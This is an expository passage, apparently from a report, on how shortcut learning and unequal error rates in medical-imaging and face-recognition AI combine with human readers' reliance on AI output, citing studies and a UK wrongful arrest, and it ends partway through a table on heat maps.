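In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital a better clue to pneumonia raised the score at the same hospitals and seems to have lowered it in Indiana, although the two confidence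 intervals for Indiana overlap.

Training a separate model for each hospital would not remove every shortcut. Mount Sinai used one company's portable scanners on its wards and another's in the emergency department, and a model could tell the two apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a model could use the type of scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

Models can also rely on signs of treatment. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no tube yet, which is when the diagnosis matters most.

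### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had collected the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way to find out what such models learn.

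The first collection combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second drew both groups from the same Spanish region, which should have left fewer differences between them. Models trained on either collection did well on new images from that collection but much worse on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second.

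A drop like this can have other causes. For example, the published images may have shown more obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but little to see on the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test, counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler models.

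DeGrave and colleagues next made saliency maps, coloured overlays showing the pixels that most influenced a model's output. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges or the patient's shoulders. A saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are, so they also trained another kind of model to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. This model changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

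Finally, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map because only the marker changed, but it comes from one pair of images.

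Testing on outside images alone would not have revealed every shortcut, because some differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both collections. A model could rely on those differences and still do well on the outside images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. Their experiments clearly show that the models used shortcuts, but do not measure how much of the performance on outside images came from real signs of disease.

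### Race, age and sex as clues

A patient's race, age or sex can also serve as a shortcut. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that models can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. Radiologists cannot do this nearly as well, so they would not notice if a disease model relied on race.

It is less clear how models predict race from medical images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, even at another institution, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well. The researchers think the models recognised other characteristics that differed between racial groups in their data. A model can therefore appear to detect race when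 it has detected something that happens to be associated with race at one hospital.

A disease model may also contain information about race without using it. To look for signs of such use, Yang and colleagues tested how well race, age and sex could be predicted from the internal calculations of models trained to diagnose disease. Models from which these were easier to predict also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. This is consistent with the models using age as a shortcut, but a correlation across models, unlike the marker swaps, does not show what happens when only the patient's age changes.

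Using information such as a patient's sex can be legitimate. Breast cancer is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would estimate the risk less accurately. The problem arises when the link between such information and disease depends on circumstances that vary from place to place, such as which patients a hospital treats.

### When the images change

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. Models that rely on shortcuts often fail after a shift, but models that learned the right features can fail too. For example, snow can hide a vehicle's outline, and a low winter sun lengthens its shadow. Camouflage is a special case because someone changes the target's appearance on purpose and can keep changing it until the detector fails. If netting lowered launchers' average score from 2 to 1.5, the software in the threshold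 example would find 69% of launchers instead of 84%.

A change in prevalence affects how often a mark is right, even if the images look the same. In the pneumonia study, at a threshold that found about 95% of pneumonia, 48% of the Mount Sinai model's positive results were right at Mount Sinai, but only 1.1% were right in Indiana. Most of that fall came from Indiana's lower prevalence. Even if the model had cleared healthy patients as well there as at Mount Sinai, only about 1.7% of its positive results would have been right. Part of the difference in prevalence may not be real, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive whenever a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

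Shifts can also undo attempts to make a model fairer. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston chest X-rays, some with methods designed to reduce differences between groups. Without these methods, the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods nearly closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy, at least on new images from the same hospital.

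The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic, they checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. In eight combinations they generally did. In three the link was weak, and in the other five the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model is fair to its own patients just because the developer found it fair elsewhere.

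For example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at nearly the same rate. When the same model was given X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Models that contained the least information about race, age and sex tended to have smaller gaps in error rates between groups at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. This is useful because developers can measure how much of this information a model contains without data from the new hospital. But making error rates more equal also made the models' probabilities less accurate for some groups, so a stated 30% risk might correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

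The problem persists in a newer kind of model, which learns from images together with text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one such model on the same Boston collection. Its under-diagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the older models, groups with more under-diagnosis had fewer false alarms, so differences in prevalence may again explain part of the gap.

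Many studies still omit the tests that would reveal such problems. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, repeatedly criticises studies for not testing their models at an outside hospital or not reporting results by patient group.

### False matches in face recognition

The best data on unequal errors outside medicine come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested hundreds of face recognition systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. For pairs of good frontal photographs, NIST sets each system's threshold so that it wrongly matches about one in 33,000 pairs of different people. In January 2025, the best system at this threshold missed 0.13% of true matches. By March 2026, the best system for police mug shots missed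 0.2% of true matches at a stricter threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

Missed matches vary fairly little between groups, but false matches vary a lot. The table shows averages for the ten best systems in the March 2025 results.

| Groups compared | Ratio of false-match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women and men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

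The extremes were much further apart, with the best system wrongly matching about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. At these rates, comparing one photograph with those of 1,000 strangers from the same group would produce 20 false matches on average for the women and 0.07 for the men.

Moderate differences in scores can produce large ratios between groups' false match rates, because false matches come from the extreme end of the score distribution. Suppose similarity scores for pairs of different people are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, and average 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. At a threshold of 1, the second group's false match rate is 1.9 times the first's. At a threshold of 4, where the first group has about one false match in 32,000 comparisons, it is 7.3 times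 the first's. Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them. A ratio therefore means little without the two rates and the threshold.

The NIST figures have other limits. Rates measured on small groups are imprecise, and dividing one by another increases the uncertainty. The tests use a person's country of birth in place of race, and countries may differ in their cameras and lighting. Some apparent false matches may be clerical errors, in which two photographs of one person carry different names. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice, though he has a commercial interest in a low figure. But NIST's photographs are of passport quality, and some evidence suggests that differences grow when images are poor.

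The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, the solicitor Iain Gould quotes Home Office figures from December 2025 that appear to come from this test.

| Group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Asian men | 5.3% |
| White men | 0% |
| People aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
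| People aged 41 to 76 | 0.1% |

Gould, who represents a man suing the police over an arrest, does not give the threshold or the number of people in each group. The threshold matters because the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said only that the software was more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian people "in some circumstances". A rate of 0% could also mean that the test included too few White men to record an error.

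The British percentages are probably shares of whole searches, each of which compares a face with many photographs. If so, they are not comparable with NIST's rates, which are for pairs.

### Did the training data cause the difference?

If a system makes more errors for some people, a police force or hospital has reason enough to be careful with it, even though unequal error rates do not show that the training data caused the difference. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, classified the sources of bias that researchers had described and found that 38% were unrepresentative data, 21% algorithm design and 19% faulty labels. The review warns that these percentages reflect how often researchers reported each source, not how much of the difference in performance it caused.

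Face recognition provides some evidence that training data matters. In a 2011 study, Western systems did better on White faces than on East Asian ones, and East Asian systems did the opposite. If East Asian faces were harder to recognise, both kinds of system should have done worse on them. After researchers showed that Microsoft's software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did badly on Black women, the company greatly improved it by balancing its training data. Guessing sex is a different task from recognising a particular person, though.

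Some evidence suggests that unequal results have causes other than unbalanced training data. In some experiments, balanced training data did not produce equal results for men and women or for different races, and less balanced data sometimes gave fairer results. Long hair can cover part of the face, and dark skin may need different lighting to show the shape of the face clearly. Image size can also differ between groups. One collection had the same number of images of African, Asian, Indian and White people, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. The database being searched can also matter, because a police database with many photographs of one group contains more potential lookalikes for an innocent member of that group, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

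The most convincing way to test whether training data causes a bias is to change only that data and retrain the model. Zech and colleagues came close when they varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate the same. Outsiders can't do the same with commercial face recognition, because companies generally keep their training data secret.

Outsiders can follow a company's systems over time. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions from eight companies in NIST's tests. Three companies had reduced their ratios of false matches for region of birth, sex and age, one company's ratios had all grown, and the other four had mixed results. This suggests that developers can reduce the differences, but the comparison doesn't show whether the successful companies did so by changing their data, their models or something else.

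## How errors of the model and of the reader add up

When a model misses more targets in one group than in another, the effect on patients depends on how readers treat the images it leaves unmarked. Suppose radiologists working alone find 80% of cancers in two groups of women, A and B. They then get software that marks 90% of the cancers in group A and 75% of those in group B. With the software, they find 95% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones, because a missing mark reassures them.

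| | Group A | Group B | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found without AI | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Cancers the AI marks | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Cancers found with AI | 89.5% | 81.25% | 8.25 |
| The same, if readers still found 80% of unmarked cancers | 93.5% | 91.25% | 2.25 |

The figure for group A is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%. Both groups gain from the AI, but there is now a gap between them that did not exist before. In general,

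gap between groups = gap in the AI's sensitivity × (share of marked cancers found − share of unmarked cancers found)

which here is 15 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 8.25 points. The technical bias and the reader's reliance on the marks multiply each other, so either one would do less damage alone. Group B is also close to losing from the arrangement, since it benefits only while the AI marks more than about 73% of its cancers.

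These readers react to a missing mark the same way for both groups, but they shouldn't. If the AI also marks 10% of healthy women in each group, a missing mark is nine times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer in group A, but only 3.6 times as common in group B. A reader who trusts the software the right amount for group A therefore trusts it too much for group B. Readers can correct for this only if someone has measured the AI's sensitivity for each group and told them.

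The example ignores false alarms and assumes that readers are equally skilled with both groups and respond to marks in the same way. It also assumes that the cancers the AI misses are no harder to see than the others, which is probably wrong. If unaided readers would find only 60% of the unmarked cancers, a gap of 5.25 points would appear even if the missing marks did not influence readers, and reliance would explain only the remaining three points.

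### A model made biased on purpose

In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested how a biased model affects diagnosis. The Hospitalist reports that the 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two cases came without AI output, to measure baseline accuracy. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2024) reports that participants also saw six AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

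According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same name (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw systematically biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The researchers controlled the predictions, so this is good evidence that a model's systematic errors carry over into clinicians' diagnoses. But the participants were answering a survey about whole cases and had no patient to re-examine. Radiologists reading a scan might lose more accuracy, or less.

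Averaging the two results can also hide harm. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. If the experimental results held there, average accuracy would rise by 2.8 points, but one patient in ten would have a much lower chance of a correct diagnosis. The average gain would disappear only when biased predictions reached 28% of patients. As with other staged errors, each biased prediction might do more harm where such predictions are rare.

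### An equally accurate model can widen a gap

A gap can grow even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors, and some residents and other physicians, from 39 countries. The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, and about a third of the photographs showed brown or black skin. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three diagnoses on a website. If the AI's suggestion differed from these, the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. The website then showed the correct answer. Doctors knew that the AI was imperfect, but not how often it was right.

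Most photographs showed one of eight main diseases. On these, the AI was right on 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. Groh and colleagues also made a second version by changing most of the AI's errors to correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin.

Their main analysis covers the first ten photographs for each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors. With the ordinary AI, the share of correct leading diagnoses on the eight diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. (These figures are low because doctors had only one photograph and had to name the disease without a list of options.)

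Without AI, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were correct five percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care doctors' were correct three points less often. The AI widened the gap by another five points for primary-care doctors but did not clearly widen it for dermatologists. These figures imply that the AI raised primary-care doctors' accuracy from about 14% to 25% on light skin and from about 11% to 17% on dark skin, a gain about half as large.

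In the example with groups A and B, the gap came from the model's unequal sensitivity. Here the model was equally accurate on light and dark skin, but doctors used its correct suggestions less often on dark skin. Wrong suggestions can explain little of the gap, because doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The AI was right on a little over half of the images, so correct suggestions must have corrected the diagnosis about nine percentage points less often on dark skin than on light.

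Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted generalists to consider diseases they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. This fits their finding that, before seeing any suggestion, primary-care doctors whose patients were mostly or all white were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. But Groh's team did not ask doctors why they accepted or rejected a suggestion. The evidence for a wider gap is also weaker for the whole list of diagnoses (*P* = 0.048) than for the leading diagnosis (*P* = 0.008), and the researchers made many comparisons. Still, testing only the model would not have revealed the wider gap.

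### Errors that stay after the AI has gone

If readers have learned a model's errors, those errors will remain when the hospital changes its software or the system breaks down. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease and invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. (Half of the volunteers learned the opposite rule.) In the first two experiments, a simulated AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly. It called the other ten positive, although only 40% of the cells in each were dark.

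In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase.

| Group | Errors on the 40% samples, first phase | Errors on the 40% samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI and then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
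| Experiment 3, AI and then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI and then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its error after it was switched off. In the third experiment, they made the error slightly less often, but the drop could have been due to chance. Practising alone first did not protect people from the biased advice, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. Noticing that the AI made mistakes, which 81% of participants in that experiment reported, did not protect them either.

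The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not used it yet.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. Inattention alone would not push answers on the evenly mixed samples in one direction, so a learned rule such as "40% dark is enough" seems more likely. In signal detection terms, the AI would have shifted their criterion lastingly. But the AI called about two in three samples positive, so people may have got used to answering "positive".

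These were volunteers working on a task they had learned minutes earlier, and nobody told them the right answers. An experienced radiologist has much more knowledge to weigh against a model's example. But a similar effect may occur in practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria.

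### From people to a model and back

Since models learn from human labels, a model can pick up a small human bias and pass it on to other people in a stronger form. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured each step of this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

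Glickman and Sharot then trained an image model on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new arrays as more sad. The same kind of model trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the amplification came from the labels.

The inconsistency of the labels mattered as much as their bias. When the researchers took correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the model's bias was also 3%. When they used random labels, of which 53% said "more sad", the model gave that answer for every array. Training should produce this result, because if nothing in the images predicts the label, a model minimises its loss by giving each image a 53% chance of "more sad", and a threshold of 50% turns every such score into "more sad". Someone who saw the 53% score would be influenced much less than someone who saw only the label.

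In the last step, 50 new people judged each array, saw the biased model's answer and could then change their own. Before they worked with the model, they called 49.9% of arrays more sad. In the trials with the model, the share they called more sad in their first answer, before seeing the model's, rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

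Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source. When they disagreed with the model, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was a person. Participants who thought it was a person still became more biased in their first answers, but less than those who knew it was an AI.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what share of a set of moving dots was going to the right, each time before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Their own estimates became more accurate if the algorithm was accurate and more biased if it was biased. Those who worked with the biased algorithm also underestimated how much it had influenced them.

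### Correcting labels that a model has drawn

Labelling images by hand is slow, so developers can have an existing model draw the boxes or outlines and ask annotators to correct them. The corrected labels then train the next model. If annotators stay close to what the model drew, some of its errors remain in the new training data.

Pathologists gave the AI's tumour cell estimates a weight of about 0.44. If annotators gave an AI-drawn outline the same weight and were otherwise unbiased, an outline that was 20% too small would still be about 9% too small after they corrected it.

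Missing boxes are probably harder to correct, as they were in the search experiments. If annotators behave like the readers of groups A and B, they will keep 95% of the correct boxes and add 40% of the missing ones. The new training set would then have labels for 89.5% of the cancers in group A and 81.25% of those in group B. Annotators working alone would have labelled 80% in both groups, so the AI would make the labels more complete but also create a gap between the groups.

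This loop can narrow the gap in the models' sensitivity. If each new model found exactly the share of cancers labelled in its training data, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 8.25, then to 4.5 and 2.5. But a new model might amplify the errors in its labels, as Glickman and Sharot's did, or annotators might learn to make the same errors as the model, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did. If group B also has fewer images, or harder ones, each new model would bring back part of the gap.

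The corrected labels would also make the old model, which drew the boxes, look better than it is if developers used them to test it. The model marked 75% of group B's cancers, but many of the cancers it missed are also absent from the labels, so its measured sensitivity in that group would be 88%. In group A, measured sensitivity would be 96% instead of 90%. The test would show a gap of about eight points between the groups, when the true gap is 15. Some test images therefore need labels from people who have not seen the model's output.

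Glickman and Sharot's experiment comes close to measuring this loop, but it covers only one cycle because they did not train another model on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Their participants also chose between two answers, whereas an annotator edits a label already on the image.

### Does unaided skill decline?

Readers who rely on AI may also lose some of their ability to find targets, which researchers call deskilling. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

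Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after Polish clinics began using AI for other examinations. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the clinics had introduced AI.

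The researchers stress in a media release carried by Scimex that their study was observational. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as workload or the choice of patients for AI, could have contributed to the drop. Detection rates, for example, vary greatly with the reason for the examination. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. Sánchez therefore treats deskilling as a possibility that such studies raise without establishing how large or lasting it is.

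That Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
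| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rise with AI was statistically significant only for the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

The Norwegian results may also mask a decline in detection. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations about two years after their first, on average, so ordinary learning could have offset a decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Allowing for uncertainty, both studies are compatible with a modest decline, such as a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 24%.

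Even a modest loss of skill among readers could matter for a group in which the AI misses more cancers, because its patients depend more on readers finding cancers the AI did not mark. In the example with groups A and B, suppose the share of unmarked cancers that readers find fell from 40% to about 32%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish detection rate. Detection would then be 89% in group A and 79% in group B, so group B would do worse than before the AI was introduced.

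### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

A wrongful arrest after a face search also requires two errors, since the software must return an innocent person and a reviewer must accept the match. If false matches are five times as common in one group as in another, and reviewers are twice as likely to accept them, innocent people in the first group face ten times the risk of wrongful arrest.

Gould describes a British arrest in which he believes both kinds of error played a part. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, and a search of the Police National Database matched a CCTV image to Alvi Choudhury, who lives more than 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. According to Gould, Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody, until officers came to interview him and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture.

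Gould argues that the officers who reviewed the match saw only that both men looked Asian and missed clear differences between them. He adds that the database photograph was more than four years old and that Choudhury had no convictions. In its guidance, the College of Policing tells officers to treat matches only as investigative leads.

This account comes from a solicitor who is suing the police on Choudhury's behalf, and it includes no reply from either force. It does not establish how the officers compared the photographs or what other evidence they had. The official admissions Gould quotes are about the software in general. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee police forces, said that the tool had an "in-built bias" and that police had used it without adequate safeguards. It also said there was no evidence of harm in any individual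 case, and Gould offers Choudhury's arrest as a counterexample.

Even if Gould's account is right, one arrest cannot show that unequal error rates caused the false match, because the software can also misidentify White men. Gould also says that Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, which suggests another way for errors to build on each other.

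## Changing when and how the AI output is shown

If readers' reliance on AI output multiplies the model's errors, a hospital or police force that cannot fix the model can still change what readers see and when. It can hold the output back until the reader has answered, add an explanation, replace a verdict with a score, or warn and train the reader. Any of these might make readers follow wrong output less often, but so can making them suspicious of all output, which leads them to reject correct output too.

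A good change to the display makes readers better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as *d*′, with correct outputs as the targets and acceptance as the response. Suppose readers accept 90% of correct outputs and 36% of wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.64. A new display then halves their acceptance of wrong outputs to 18%. If readers have become more suspicious but no better at telling the outputs apart, *d*′ is still 1.64 and they accept only 77% of correct outputs. Across 140 correct and 60 wrong outputs, they would accept 11 fewer wrong outputs but reject 19 more correct ones.

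### A first answer before the AI's

A reader who must answer before seeing the AI output searches the image without the AI's marks and forms a judgement the AI has not yet influenced. The order would make no difference to a reader who combined evidence perfectly, because multiplying the odds by the image's evidence and by the AI's gives the same result in either order. Changing the order can therefore help only with habits such as ending the search early or staying close to the first number seen.

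Experiments with older mammography software suggest that these habits matter. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which radiologists who saw the software's marks from the start read faster but found fewer cancers than they did without the software. It also cites research in which a poor system did significant harm when radiologists used it this way.

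A recent experiment found little difference between showing radiologists the AI's category before they answered and showing it afterward. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers moved the AI's category by one step on 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists who saw the wrong category before answering followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they answered first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

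With so few readings, the data are consistent with answering first having lowered the rate by as much as 12 percentage points or raised it by as much as eight. The two rates also measure slightly different things. When the AI came first, radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway apparently counted as having followed it, but when it came second, only those whose first answer was correct could count. Committing to the right answer gave these radiologists little protection. If about 86% of their first answers were right, as unaided answers were on the unaltered mammograms, they had about 155 correct answers and changed 39% of them after seeing the AI's.

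First answers may also stop being independent of the AI as the reader sees more of its output. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had 110 people in London judge 160 pairs of faces, each first unaided and then with the output of a face recognition system. Among those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", unaided answers shifted further toward "match" within the first 40 pairs and stayed there. Nine in ten pairs did match, and people saw this repeatedly in the labels. A radiologist's first answer on the fiftieth mammogram of the day may similarly reflect the AI's output on the previous 49. People can also search less carefully when they know that marks will follow, as in the earlier experiment where they covered less of the image before the software marked it.

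Answering before seeing the AI output takes longer, because the AI can no longer help the reader get through easy images faster. In the German screening programme, radiologists typically read examinations tagged "normal" about 14 seconds faster than those without a tag or an alert. If hiding the tags added that time to each tagged examination, one reading of the AI group's 260,739 examinations would take about 600 hours longer. The actual increase would be smaller, since the tagged images are easier and would be read faster even without the tag. The programme's "safety net" adds less time because it interrupts only when the radiologist has called an examination unsuspicious that the AI rated highly suspicious, which happened for fewer than 2% of the women.

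Answering first can also make people reluctant to accept good advice. Mueller's participants knew that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests, and it made no errors on their pairs, but none of them reached 100% accuracy by following it. But everyone answered before seeing the system's output, so the experiment does not show whether seeing it first would have made them follow it more.

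Showing AI output from the start can also help if the AI is accurate. Brancato, Magni and Saieva found that radiologists' mean sensitivity on mammograms rose from 69.2% to 84.5% when the AI output was visible throughout. The standard deviation between radiologists fell from 15.6 to 8.1 points, which suggests that the weaker ones gained most. Whether to delay the output therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much sooner radiologists stop searching when it leaves something unmarked.

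Recording the first answer may not prevent errors, but it lets a hospital see what the AI is changing. In the Romanian residents' second readings, Cîrlig and colleagues could separate changes of category from changes of confidence alone. When residents changed the category, their reasons were fairly balanced, and included that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that stored only the final report could not tell whether the AI had led a reader to look again or had only reassured them.

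### What a heat map can and cannot reveal

An explanation should help a reader tell a good output from a bad one. If an AI flags a mammogram as suspicious because of a metal marker in the corner, a saliency map that highlights the marker gives the radiologist a reason to disregard the AI's output. This works only if the map accurately shows which parts of the image influenced the output and the reader can judge whether the highlighted area matters.

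Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, begins with the score the model has already calculated. Near the end of the calculation, the model has several coarse grids, each showing how strongly some learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. The software works out how much the score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages the result over the grid to get a weight. At each position,

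heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

where *A*₁ is the first grid's value at that position and *w*₁ is its weight. Suppose the first grid responds to spiky edges and has a weight of 0.8, and the second responds to smooth, round shapes and has a weight of −0.3. A place with values of 5 and 1 gets a heat of 3.7. A place with values of 1 and 4 gets 0.8 − 1.2, or −0.4, which the formula turns into zero.

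The radiologist sees only the colours, so cannot know that the first place is hot because of spiky edges. A scar and a cancer can both have such edges, so a hot spot in a sensible place does not show that the model has distinguished between them. The formula also makes everything below zero look the same, which hides evidence against cancer. Software often rescales the colours so that the hottest point is red, even if the score is low.

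The grids can also be very coarse. Each cell of a seven-by-seven grid covers about 2.6 by 3.4 centimetres of an 18-by-24-centimetre mammogram. The tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer may occupy a small fraction of one cell, so some models use finer grids.

A heat map of the areas that raised the model's cancer score is also of little use when that score is too low. If the model misses a tumour, the map may show nothing there, which is as reassuring as a missing mark. Heat maps therefore seem better suited to exposing false alarms than missed cancers.

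Researchers can check a heatmap by seeing whether its hottest point falls inside a box a radiologist has drawn around the lesion, a test known as the Pointing Game. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which Grad-CAM passed 41% of the time and two related methods passed 30% and 35%. The results were almost the same when the comparison included only cancers the model had correctly identified. A failure can mean that the heatmap misrepresents the model's calculation or that the model relied on something outside the lesion. The second would be useful to know, but researchers can't distinguish the two with this test. Using the whole breast may also be appropriate for a model that predicts cancer several years ahead.

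Of the 14 studies in that review, five assessed only whether the explanations looked plausible, and nine measured their quality in some way. None tested whether the explanations helped people who read mammograms.

### Do heat maps help readers reject wrong output?

The experiment with six radiologists tested this in a third round of readings. The table shows how often they followed a wrong category with and without Grad-CAM heat maps.

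| | AI category only | AI category and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong category shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
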